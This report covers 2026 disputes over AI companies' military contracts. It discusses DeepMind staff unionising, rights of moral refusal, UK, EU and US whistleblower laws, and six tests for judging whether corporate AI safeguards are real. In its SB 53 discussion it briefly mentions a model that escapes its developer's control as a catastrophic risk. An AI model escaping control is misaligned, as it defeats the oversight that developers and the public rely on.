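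Such departures also complicate Turner's plan. If a scientist who was likely to leave soon anyway quits over a contract, the company loses only the months they would otherwise have stayed. Nobody has said when Dean began to think about his company. But a manager who knows that rivals are trying to hire all the best researchers has less reason to believe that giving up a contract would keep them.

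### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the April letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. That was about 0.5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce, compared with nearly 5 per cent for the Maven letter.

Some engineers were easier to replace, or feared that they were. Laura Nolan (not the Fortune reporter of the same name), who resigned from Google over Maven, blamed staff caution on layoffs, cost-cutting and the hope that AI would take over engineering work. Her explanation fits ordinary staff better than leading AI researchers, whom rivals were offering huge sums. A third of the April signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

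Many employees also didn't know what Google was doing. In 2018 they had three months to argue about Maven before Google announced it would not renew the contract. In 2026 Google never announced the deal internally, and Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat. The DeepMind researcher said that a staff memo about military partnerships did not mention the contract and that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Google had shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network since Maven, according to Laura Nolan, so news spread more slowly among employees who might have objected.

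Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so staff could hardly argue that a refusal would keep AI off classified networks. By 1 May the Pentagon had named eight companies, including Google, with agreements for AI on those networks. With Maven, by contrast, other companies had taken over Google's work only after it left.

Above all, refusing had become dangerous. The contract income at stake was not obviously larger than in 2018, since Google's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, according to The Jerusalem Post. But the government had shown with Anthropic that it might punish a supplier for refusing. Google Cloud had $240 billion of orders still to fulfil. If a similar designation had driven away customers with 2 per cent of those orders, Google would have lost $4.8 billion in sales, 24 times the maximum value of the 2025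 agreement. Turner had warned Google's lawyers that the threat to Anthropic could be used against Google in any future negotiation, and urged them to file their own brief. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

The threat and the competitors' contracts probably explain most of Google's decision. The protest stayed small partly because staff were poorly informed, but even a letter with 4,000 names would have had to outweigh billions of dollars in possible losses. By May, the DeepMind researcher had already reduced their aims, hoping that staff could use "the little leverage that exists" to make Google's leaders commit to more transparency.

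## Unions, refusal rights and whistleblower law

About a week after Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon, employees at Google DeepMind's London office asked the company to recognise a union. The petitions and private appeals that spring had depended on executives choosing to listen, and the organisers wanted rights that management could not ignore. Whistleblower and labour laws already give AI staff some such rights, but they protect people who report crimes or serious dangers much more than people who object to a lawful customer.

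### The union drive at DeepMind

The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers, and Unite, a large general union, made the request together. The CWU's members at DeepMind had backed it by 98 per cent, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many of the office's roughly 1,000 staff had joined the union, and the workforce as a whole had not voted.

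The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli armed forces from using its AI. They also asked Google to:

- restore its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms
- create an independent body to oversee ethics
- let individual employees refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct leverage, and could only point out a problem and make a controversial project too much trouble for the company to continue. In the cost model, that means raising C until it exceeds V.

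Google turned down voluntary union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the public body that mediates workplace disputes, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Google called this "a standard next step" and said it valued direct dialogue with employees.

On 1 December staff were still waiting for a ballot, which would now cover 1,200 people. Steinhorn interviewed two anonymous organisers for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), published in a newsletter sympathetic to labour. They described management as "timid", particularly since Sofia Liguori's public resignation in October. They also said management had first argued that unions were undemocratic and now argued that staff could bargain only over hours and holiday pay.

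Both unions had already campaigned for recognition across Google UK after the layoffs of 2023, mainly over job security, pay and discipline (Unite, *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*). The case reached the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that decides such claims, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026. A third union, Prospect, can now recruit at Google's UK offices because a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

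### What Google would have to negotiate

If the talks fail, the unions can ask the tribunal to impose recognition. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide, sets out the rules for applications made since 30 October 2026. A union wins a ballot if most of those who vote support it. If 600 of the 1,200 staff voted, 301 votes would be enough. An earlier rule also required support from 40 per cent of the whole group, which would have meant 480 votes.

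But recognition of this kind obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, the same three subjects covered by the unions' formal request. Management's argument is therefore correct about compulsory bargaining. Such bargaining does not cover business strategy or corporate governance, according to Newswav's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. The two sides may agree to bargain over anything else, including a right to refuse work, but the organisers would still need Google's consent for the demands that started the campaign.

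They could try to force that consent with a strike. The CWU's campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. British law protects a strike only if the union holds a proper ballot and the dispute relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

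On that reasoning, DeepMind staff would be safer striking for a right to refuse military work than for an end to the Pentagon contract, but they would still face some risk. Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute in 1982, and a judge in the House of Lords warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into an employment dispute merely by demanding a new contract term.

A strike could still hurt Google even if it were unlawful. The organisers told Steinhorn that the company is very worried about losing researchers and that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Liguori argued that models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, so their makers "cannot afford strikes", though she added that DeepMind was not close to one. The organisers want to act soon, before employers can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

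### How a right to refuse would work

The CWU calls its demand a "right of moral refusal". To be useful, such a right needs a definition of the work it covers, a promise of other work at the same pay, and someone other than the employee's manager to settle disputes.

Medical staff in Britain have had a legal right to refuse some work for decades. The Abortion Act 1967 lets people with a conscientious objection refuse "to participate in any treatment" under the act, except in an emergency. Two midwives in Glasgow argued that this let them refuse to supervise colleagues who cared for abortion patients. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the right covers hands-on participation but not management or support.

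Most AI work has no obvious equivalent of hands-on participation. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for schools, hospitals and the Pentagon at once, and has no separate military task to decline. A right to refuse only work on military projects would leave out most of the people whose work the Pentagon uses, while a right to refuse everything that might help the Pentagon would let an objector refuse nearly the whole job.

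In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a Jehovah's Witness should receive unemployment benefits after he quit because his employer had moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He said he could in good conscience have produced steel that somebody else turned into a tank, and the Court declined to judge where he had drawn the line. Most AI researchers' work is closer to producing the steel than to making the turrets, and they may have to decide for themselves whether that is far enough from the weapon. The ruling did not give him a right to keep his job while refusing the work. A separate US law requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless the burden is substantial, but it offers little protection to someone whose objection is political.

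The other weakness is that a company can replace employees who refuse. Suppose a military project needs 10 engineers and 200 employees have the skills. The company can staff it until 191 of them refuse. If only 12 employees had the skills, three refusals would stop the project.

The right would therefore have most effect on specialised tasks for a particular customer. Google's reported contract requires the company to help adjust safety filters at the government's request, and an engineer could refuse that task while continuing to work on Gemini. An OpenAI engineer could also decline a posting to a military command. The employee would still need to know what the task is for, which may not be possible if the customer's work is secret.

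A company might find a right to refuse projects quite attractive. It gives the irreplaceable scientist in the cost model a reason to stay, and it causes little disruption if colleagues take over the work she declines. In that case, the right mainly reassures staff. They would learn more if management also had to report how many people had refused each project, since a manager can easily overlook a few quiet reassignments.

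### What whistleblower law protects

DeepMind's London staff work under British law. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information about certain kinds of wrongdoing if they reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. Most of these kinds involve a breach of the law, but a danger to "the health or safety of any individual" counts even without one, and that individual can be abroad.

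An engineer with evidence that a model misidentified people as targets might be protected even if the contract was lawful, but one who simply thinks that Google should not supply armies would not be, because the act protects disclosures of information, not opinions. Anyone who goes to the press must meet stricter conditions, such as having told the employer first or having good reason to fear retaliation. The act does not protect a disclosure that is a crime, as leaking official secrets can be.

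The act also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. DeepMind therefore cannot enforce its lifetime ban on disparagement against such disclosures, but the ban may still deter employees who aren't sure theirs would be protected. One employee said that even an unenforceable clause exists "to basically intimidate people", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Google's concessions in November did not end the dispute, because staff who have already signed want the clause removed from their own contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). By December the company was considering removing it.

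Four other laws, one of them still a bill, matter for AI staff elsewhere:

| Law | Who can use it | What it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | Reports of a breach of the act, or of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
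| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", under the EU whistleblower directive | Applies from August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
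| US National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Most private-sector employees below the rank of supervisor | "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection" | In force since 1935 |

SB 53 addresses the fears of safety researchers more than those of the Maven or Nimbus protesters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not cover a lawful air strike planned with Gemini, even if the strike killed more than 50 people.

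SB 53 also covers few people. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour probably qualifies, but an engineer like Liguori, who worked on electricity grids, probably would not. Those who qualify are protected when they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report to a newspaper.

Other Californian employees can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which forbids employers to punish them for reporting illegal conduct or refusing to take part in it. The section doesn't protect AI staff who refuse work permitted under "all lawful use" terms, because that work is legal.

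Europe's rules have a similar gap. The EU whistleblower directive protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the AI Act or other EU law, and it generally requires a substantive reply within three months. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A Google researcher in Paris could report that the company had broken its duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, but could not use the AI Act to challenge what an army did with a military version. The directive doesn't apply in London, because Britain has left the EU.

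The proposed US law would have the broadest scope because it would cover some dangers that are not illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not make them sign these rights away. The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Even under this law, an objector to a military contract would have to show a specific danger, and the Pentagon would reply that the contract made the country safer.

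US federal law also forbids Pentagon contractors to punish employees who report illegality, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with a contract. The law protects them only if they report to an approved recipient, such as Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager. It largely excludes work for intelligence agencies, which have separate channels, and this is a serious limitation for anyone worried about surveillance.

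### American labour law and dismissed protesters

American employers can dismiss most staff for any reason the law does not forbid. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees from punishment for acting together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. Steinhorn notes that only 3.7 per cent of Americans in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, so this protection matters more to them than the rules on bargaining.

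The National Labor Relations Act plainly protects a petition about pay, but it might not protect one about a customer. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but warned that some issues are too remote from their interests as employees. The killing of civilians abroad is more serious than overtime, but it is further from what the act protects. As in Britain, staff would probably have a stronger claim to protection if they demanded a right to refuse the work, because that is a condition of their own employment.

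Legal protection also depends on how employees protest. In 1939 the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Fansteel* that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized its buildings in a sit-down strike. The ruling is a serious obstacle for the Google and Microsoft employees who occupied executives' offices, but not for anyone Google dismissed in 2024 merely for standing nearby.

An earlier dispute at Google nearly led to a ruling on whether section 7 protects ethical protest. In 2019 the company dismissed several employees who had been organising, some of them against possible work for the US border agency. Google said they had broken its data-security rules. The labour board's lawyers filed a complaint in December 2020 over two of the dismissals, and later took up the case of the border protesters. The parties reached private settlements before any judge had ruled on whether section 7 covered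 the protest.

### The companies' own channels

Most employees with a concern will raise it within the company first. When Google staff complained about the ban on criticism, the company pointed to its internal channels for concerns about safety and responsibility. In June 2026, Microsoft promised an anonymous channel for reporting misuse.

Outsiders have struggled to compare such channels because companies rarely published the rules. OpenAI released its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

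Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 described part of its system for handling staff complaints. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and could take complaints about that officer to the board. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, a promise that DeepMind's contracts did not include.

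SB 53 now requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report dangers. They must also send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors every quarter. This is a clear improvement on a hotline that gives staff no reply, but the company need not tell the public, or even other employees, what it found. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary, without names, of the reports that office has reviewed, which may give outsiders a first idea of how often staff use the law.

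A reporting channel also needs a rule to judge complaints against, and Google dropped its clearest ones, the bans on weapons and surveillance, in February 2025.

In 2026 Google also transferred its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared the team would lose independence and access to the research. The division's president, Kent Walker, had defended the Pentagon contract to staff in April. A central team may apply Google's rules more consistently across its products, but it is not the independent body the union asked for.

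### Why employers want limits

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict all of these rights. Stolen model weights or details of a security flaw could do great harm, so no AI company will let each employee decide what to publish. Customers, including hospitals and banks with no connection to war, also expect confidentiality.

Classified work adds legal duties that the company cannot waive. An employee who gives classified information to an uncleared union official or ethics adviser may be committing a crime. The government can also withdraw a clearance, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) American courts have mostly declined to review the reasons. An engineer who loses a clearance may also lose the job, even if the employer wants to protect them. An independent ethics body could avoid part of this problem by including members with clearances, but those members could tell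 other staff very little about what they saw.

Employers also need to assign work. If staff could decline any customer they disliked, colleagues would have to do the unpopular jobs, and a team might fail mid-project. The Pentagon already worries that a supplier will withdraw at a bad moment, and it would probably see the same risk in a union that could stop work on Gemini. A fair policy could meet some of this concern by requiring notice and, like the Abortion Act, not allowing refusals in emergencies.

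These reasons support limits on what staff disclose and when they can stop work. They give much less support to a lifelong ban on criticism, because an employee can call a contract immoral without revealing anything secret.

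## How an outsider can tell whether a safeguard is real

Legal protections only help employees report problems they know about. Journalists, investors and officials outside the company know even less, and they can't easily tell a review board that can stop a contract from one that can't. American judges had a similar difficulty after Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964, and researchers have since measured how often the judges relied on appearances.

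### How judges mistook policies for results

According to CASBS's *Working law*, a summary of a book by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, the law on workplace discrimination was so broad and ambiguous that managers played a critical part in shaping what it meant in daily practice. Employers set up anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, although the law did not explicitly require them. *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's earlier studies, explains that some of these measures spread between employers because they were good at showing effort.

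Sociologists use the term "symbolic compliance" when an organisation displays respect for a law, whether or not anyone's conduct changes. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied how judges responded to it in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the mere presence of a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power, or when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's motive.

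*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won. Other things being equal, each policy or procedure that a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about 67 per cent, and each one that a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 per cent. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one that a judge had examined and found adequate. Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

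Two of the cases show the difference between accepting a policy and examining it. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee accused her immediate supervisor of harassment, but the company's procedure required her to complain to him first. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company cited its rule against employing relatives to justify denying a woman a promotion. The court ruled for the woman after checking how the company had used the rule and finding that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there.

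Research on corporate diversity programmes suggests that an outsider should look for a person or committee with a duty to produce a result. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of their diversity programmes. Training managers on diversity and rating them on it did least to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for progress had the broadest effect and made the other programmes work better. This was not an experiment, because employers chose their own programmes.

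### Six questions

The research and the disputes over AI suggest six questions about any safeguard:

1. Does it bind the customer, or only state an intention?
2. Can whoever runs it see the use?
3. Can they stop the use, and have they ever done so at a cost?
4. Who outside the company can check?
5. Can the company remove it quietly?
6. Would it still work if no employee were watching?

Some safeguards, such as an internal review, restrain the company rather than the customer. To judge these, an outsider first needs to know whether the company has to comply with them.

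### Binding the customer and seeing the use

A supplier can enforce a customer's duty but not a stated intention, such as Google's "should not" wording. Either may reassure a worried employee who has read only a summary, so a company that mainly wants to calm its staff has little reason to negotiate for a duty.

A company can formally meet this test with a real duty that covers only what other rules already forbid, as OpenAI did with its weapons clause. A duty can also bind the wrong party. In one of the disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, New York's police had been barred since 2020 from using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, but in June 2024 a fire marshal ran a search for them to identify a suspect from a protest at Columbia University.

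A duty has no effect on a use if nobody who could enforce the duty knows about that use. Staff can still find the duty reassuring, so a promise about a classified network may satisfy them without protecting anyone. The second question therefore filters out measures that sound effective but could not work.

Access can meet the second test on paper but show the wrong thing or come too late. Microsoft's invoices showed how much its customer stored, but not why. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found that product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when they were about to launch it. The reviewers could see the product by then, but had little time to change it.

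### Stopping a use at a cost

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Coworkers were generally friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff couldn't require changes before a launch and had to win over product teams one at a time. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way". A director at another company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

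The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample may not be typical. Still, the findings are consistent with a separate survey they cite, in which 80 per cent of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

A company can easily give a board the power to stop any contract if it expects the board never to use it. A refusal that cost the company money is better evidence that the safeguard is real, because a company that wanted a safeguard only for show would be less willing to take the loss. Economists first developed this reasoning to explain how job applicants signal their ability to employers.

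An employer can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that education can help the employer judge this even if it teaches nothing useful. If studying is easier for able people, they may find a degree worth the effort when others don't, so having one is evidence of ability.

The same reasoning applies to a company that refuses a contract. Suppose, with invented figures, that the contract is worth $100 million and that refusing it would save $60 million by keeping staff who would otherwise leave. A management that cares only about money signs, because refusing would lose it $40 million. A management that would also pay $50 million to avoid the customer's intended use refuses. Staff can therefore tell from a refusal which kind of management they have. But if the contract were worth only $40 million, both kinds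 would refuse, and staff couldn't tell which they had.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an international relations paper, distinguishes two ways a signal can be costly. The sender bears a sunk cost whatever it does later, but tying its hands hurts it only if it breaks its word. A 2023 CSET brief applied both ideas to AI and gave public commitments to test models as an example of tied hands. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was mostly a sunk cost, whereas a company that publishes a precise contract clause ties its hands, because reporters can quote the clause if the company breaks it.

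Research on ethics washing, the use of ethical language mainly to protect a reputation, also supports considering how much a safeguard requires of a company. Smith and colleagues associate ethics washing with activities that require little and barely affect a company's products. High-level principles are easy to use this way, while internal audits are harder to carry out and less common.

A safeguard that costs a company money may still not be real. The company might spend heavily on an ethics office that can't stop anything, or present a commercial decision as a matter of principle, as Google may have done with JEDI. An outsider should therefore ask what the company would have done without the principle.

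The absence of a refusal proves less than a refusal does. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes how even well-intentioned developers may be unable to afford better practices if their competitors don't adopt them. A company that has never turned down a contract may be insincere, or it may have been unable to afford to lose one.

### Checks from outside and quiet removal

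A company that reports on its own safeguard has a reason to report success. An outsider with access and a right to publish can contradict that report, so a company has more to lose by letting one in if its safeguard is ineffective.

Companies and governments often resist such checks. Pi and colleagues drew 87 candidate disputes over AI from an incident database, earlier studies and the news, and kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coding in 12 cases, mostly because evidence was missing. The team sorted the responses to these demands into six types: denying responsibility, denying or playing down harm, restricting challenges, justifying the system, avoiding scrutiny, and making small or late concessions.

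The case table shows that organisations justified the system in 20 of the 43 disputes and avoided scrutiny in 16, including those over Maven and Nimbus. All the disputes were public, so the counts don't show how organisations respond to complaints that never reach the press.

A company can nominally meet the fourth test by hiring an outside assessor and then controlling the question it examines, the staff it meets or the passages it publishes. Outsiders then learn little from the assessor's reputation. A better sign is that the assessor has already published an unwelcome finding, as METR did at Anthropic.

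The fifth question is how long the safeguard will last. If a company can drop it without anyone noticing, it may last only as long as the pressure that produced it. Ethics teams are especially easy to drop unnoticed. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in the United States, conducted between February and July 2023. It describes small, new teams that depended partly on contractors and volunteers, in a field that had seen three years of recurring layoffs.

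Reorganisations can have a similar effect without any dismissals or changes to published policy. An intern on one of the teams that Ali and colleagues studied had three bosses in three months and could not find out what his predecessors had tried. Ethics staff who relied on persuasion lost the contacts they needed each time the company rearranged its teams.

A company can nominally pass the fifth test by keeping a safeguard's name while changing what it does. OpenAI can alter its classifiers, and Google must adjust its filters when the government asks. Neither has to change a public document to do so. An organisation can also fail to deliver an improvement it promised. In a 2017 settlement, Idaho agreed to replace a formula that set budgets for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. In March 2025 a court found the responsible department in contempt because of delays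 in carrying out the settlement. Pi and colleagues recommend treating implementation as a separate stage that needs its own pressure.

### With no employee watching

The sixth question comes closest to the definition of a risk-reducing measure. Unlike a question-and-answer session with executives, a technical block still stops a request even if every employee has lost interest in the contract.

Some safeguards depend on one person's courage. A man who had started the AI ethics work at his company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to become its whistleblower. If a serious problem appeared shortly before a launch, he would have had to tell the team to cancel the launch, with no protection. After he left, the company could still describe its ethics process in the same words, even though the person who made it work was gone.

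An automated filter that blocks only people who openly state a forbidden purpose passes this test, because it will run for years with nobody watching, but it will not block much. A whistleblower channel fails the test because it needs employees who pay attention, yet it can still prevent harm. The value of a measure that fails depends on how well the company protects the people who watch.

### Nine measures compared

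The table applies the questions to measures from the disputes, using the public record as of early December 2026. "Not known" means the record doesn't contain the answer.

| Measure | Does it bind? | Sees the use? | Can stop it, and has at a cost? | Outside check? | Quiet removal possible? | Works unwatched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 principles | Google only | A project's stated purpose | Yes; cost doubtful (JEDI) | Of the text only | No; the press noticed | Doubtful (Dragonfly) |
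| Microsoft's first review | No | Company records, not customer files | Stopped nothing | No | One-off | No; it followed press reports |
| Microsoft's second review | It enforced terms that bind the customer | Company records, not customer files | Yes, at a small cost | Partly, by journalists | One-off | No; it needed leaks |
| Palantir's filter | Not known | Requests; the rest not known | Not known | None known | Not known | Not known |
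| OpenAI's contract text | Yes, but narrowly | Not known | Can terminate; no known case | Of the published part | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI's cleared engineers | No | Some uses, probably | No known power | No | Probably | No; they are the watchers |
| Google's "should not" wording | No | Probably not | No | Only through leaks | Probably | No |
| Google's drone contest review | Google only | Yes, before the work began | Yes; left a $100 million contest | Only through leaks | Not known | Apparently |
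| Outside assessors of 2026 | No | Parts of training and testing | No | Yes, with redactions | Unlikely | Partly; they need staff to talk |

An outsider shouldn't add up the answers as if they were points, because one bad answer can make a measure fail completely. If reviewers notice a forbidden use with probability *s*, and stop a noticed use with probability *r*, they prevent a share *s* × *r* of such uses. A supplier that has an unlimited right to end a contract (*r* = 1) but notices only one forbidden use in 20 can prevent at most 5 per cent of them. Stronger contract language would not raise that figure, but better access might.

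The drone contest review has the best record of stopping something, although Google publicly gave a different reason for withdrawing. The outside assessors, by contrast, are well known but cannot stop anything. They could still make other safeguards easier to judge. For example, if an assessor published how often a company's monitors had halted a training run, outsiders could fill in part of the table.

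Palantir's row is nearly empty, but that does not show that its filter was a sham. Secrecy rules may explain some of the other gaps, though a company could fill several of them without endangering anyone. OpenAI could say, for example, whether its cleared staff may read usage logs and whether they may suspend an account. If a company could easily give a favourable answer but doesn't, outsiders have some reason to expect an unfavourable one.

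### How far one refusal should move an outsider

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to update a belief when new evidence arrives. They estimate how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false, then multiply their prior odds by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a company's safeguard would hold when it became expensive. Suppose also that in any year, a company whose safeguard would hold has a 40 per cent chance of publicly refusing a valuable contract, and a company whose safeguard would not hold has a 5 per cent chance, perhaps because it has another reason to refuse. A refusal is eight times as likely from the first company, so seeing one raises the odds to 24 to 7, or about 77 per cent.

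| Invented figures: evidence from one year | Chance if the safeguard would hold | Chance if it would not | Outsider's estimate, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company refuses a valuable contract | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| The company refuses a contract it hardly wanted | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| No reported misuse on an ordinary network | 94% | 70% | 37% |
| No reported misuse on a classified network | 99.8% | 99% | 30% |

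A single costly refusal should therefore change an outsider's mind a good deal, but it shouldn't settle whether the safeguard is real. The result depends heavily on the assumption that companies with weak safeguards make such refusals in 5 per cent of years. If they did so in 20 per cent of years, the estimate would rise only to 46 per cent.

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that its current leaders will defend two particular red lines, but much weaker evidence that they would delay a profitable model. Any past refusal becomes weaker evidence once the executives responsible for it leave.

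The last two rows of the table also assume that misuse occurs in 10 per cent of years with a strong safeguard and 50 per cent with a weak one. On an ordinary network, the public learns of misuse 60 per cent of the time, so a quiet year, with no publicly known misuse, is mildly encouraging. On a classified network, the public learns of it 2 per cent of the time. A quiet year is then almost equally likely with either safeguard, and raises the estimated chance that the safeguard is strong from 30 to 30.2 per cent. Ten quiet years would raise it only to about 32 per cent, if each year were independent of the others.

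On a classified network, a lack of public reports that a safeguard has blocked something is only weak evidence that the safeguard doesn't work. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked an illegal search, the public would probably not hear about it. For a better estimate, an outsider has to look for evidence that isn't secret, such as the supplier's contractual rights or a report by an inspector with a security clearance.

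### Why the tests measure effect and not motive

None of the six questions requires an outsider to know a company's motives. Palantir may have offered its filter because its engineers sincerely feared misuse, and OpenAI's leaders may have shared their employees' worries. But a supplier's good intentions don't help a person whose phone records an agency has searched.

Judging a company by its motives can even make an outsider easier to fool. The judges in Edelman and colleagues' sample relied most on policies and procedures when they had to decide something they couldn't observe. An outsider can't observe whether an AI company is sincere either, and will be tempted to rely on its published principles and the reputation of its advisers.

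A company can also adopt a good safeguard for poor reasons. Ali and colleagues interviewed one ethics worker who rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A team that accepted her changes for commercial reasons made the same changes as one that cared about fairness. Smith and colleagues similarly treat ethics washing as a gap between a company's principles and its regular practice, not as any particular activity.

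Motive still helps predict what a company will do. Managers who dislike a use are more likely to refuse it in a situation the rules don't cover, or after the contract has become more valuable. But outsiders can estimate motive only from what the managers have done, so the third question includes the company's record as well as its powers.

### Promises made for show that later bind

A more serious objection is that a company may come to keep a promise that was empty when it was made. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that companies can improve by describing ideals they don't yet meet. Employees and critics can then hold the companies to those ideals, and managers may come to believe what they say. On this view, an outsider who dismisses every promise a company doesn't yet keep could discourage companies from making promises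 that would eventually have changed their conduct.

Some evidence for this comes from employment. Kalev and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Jonathan Leonard, of 3,091 federal contractors with plans for hiring more women and Black workers. The contractors' goals were far too optimistic and almost no contractor met them, but the goals still had positive effects on hiring. These promises were unusual, however, because the government required contractors to review their workforces every year, set timetables and make a member of staff responsible.

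Several AI companies' written commitments have later affected what the companies did. Microsoft relied on its standard terms when it cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit, and OpenAI relied on its *Preparedness Framework* when it paused some training in August 2026. OpenAI's announced red lines also gave employees and customers a standard for criticising the first text of its Pentagon contract, and the company soon expanded that text.

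Other promises gave way once they became inconvenient, as OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety and Google's bans on weapons and surveillance did.

Most of the promises that had an effect were specific enough for someone to identify a breach. OpenAI's promise of computing power was too vague for that. The people enforcing the promises also had evidence from leaked documents, a published contract or the company's own tests. Such evidence is usually missing on a classified network, so the argument about aspirational talk is weakest for the contracts that worried staff most in 2026.

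A promise can also reduce the pressure that might have made it binding. The assurances DeepMind's managers gave Alex Turner before Google signed its Pentagon contract may have had this effect.
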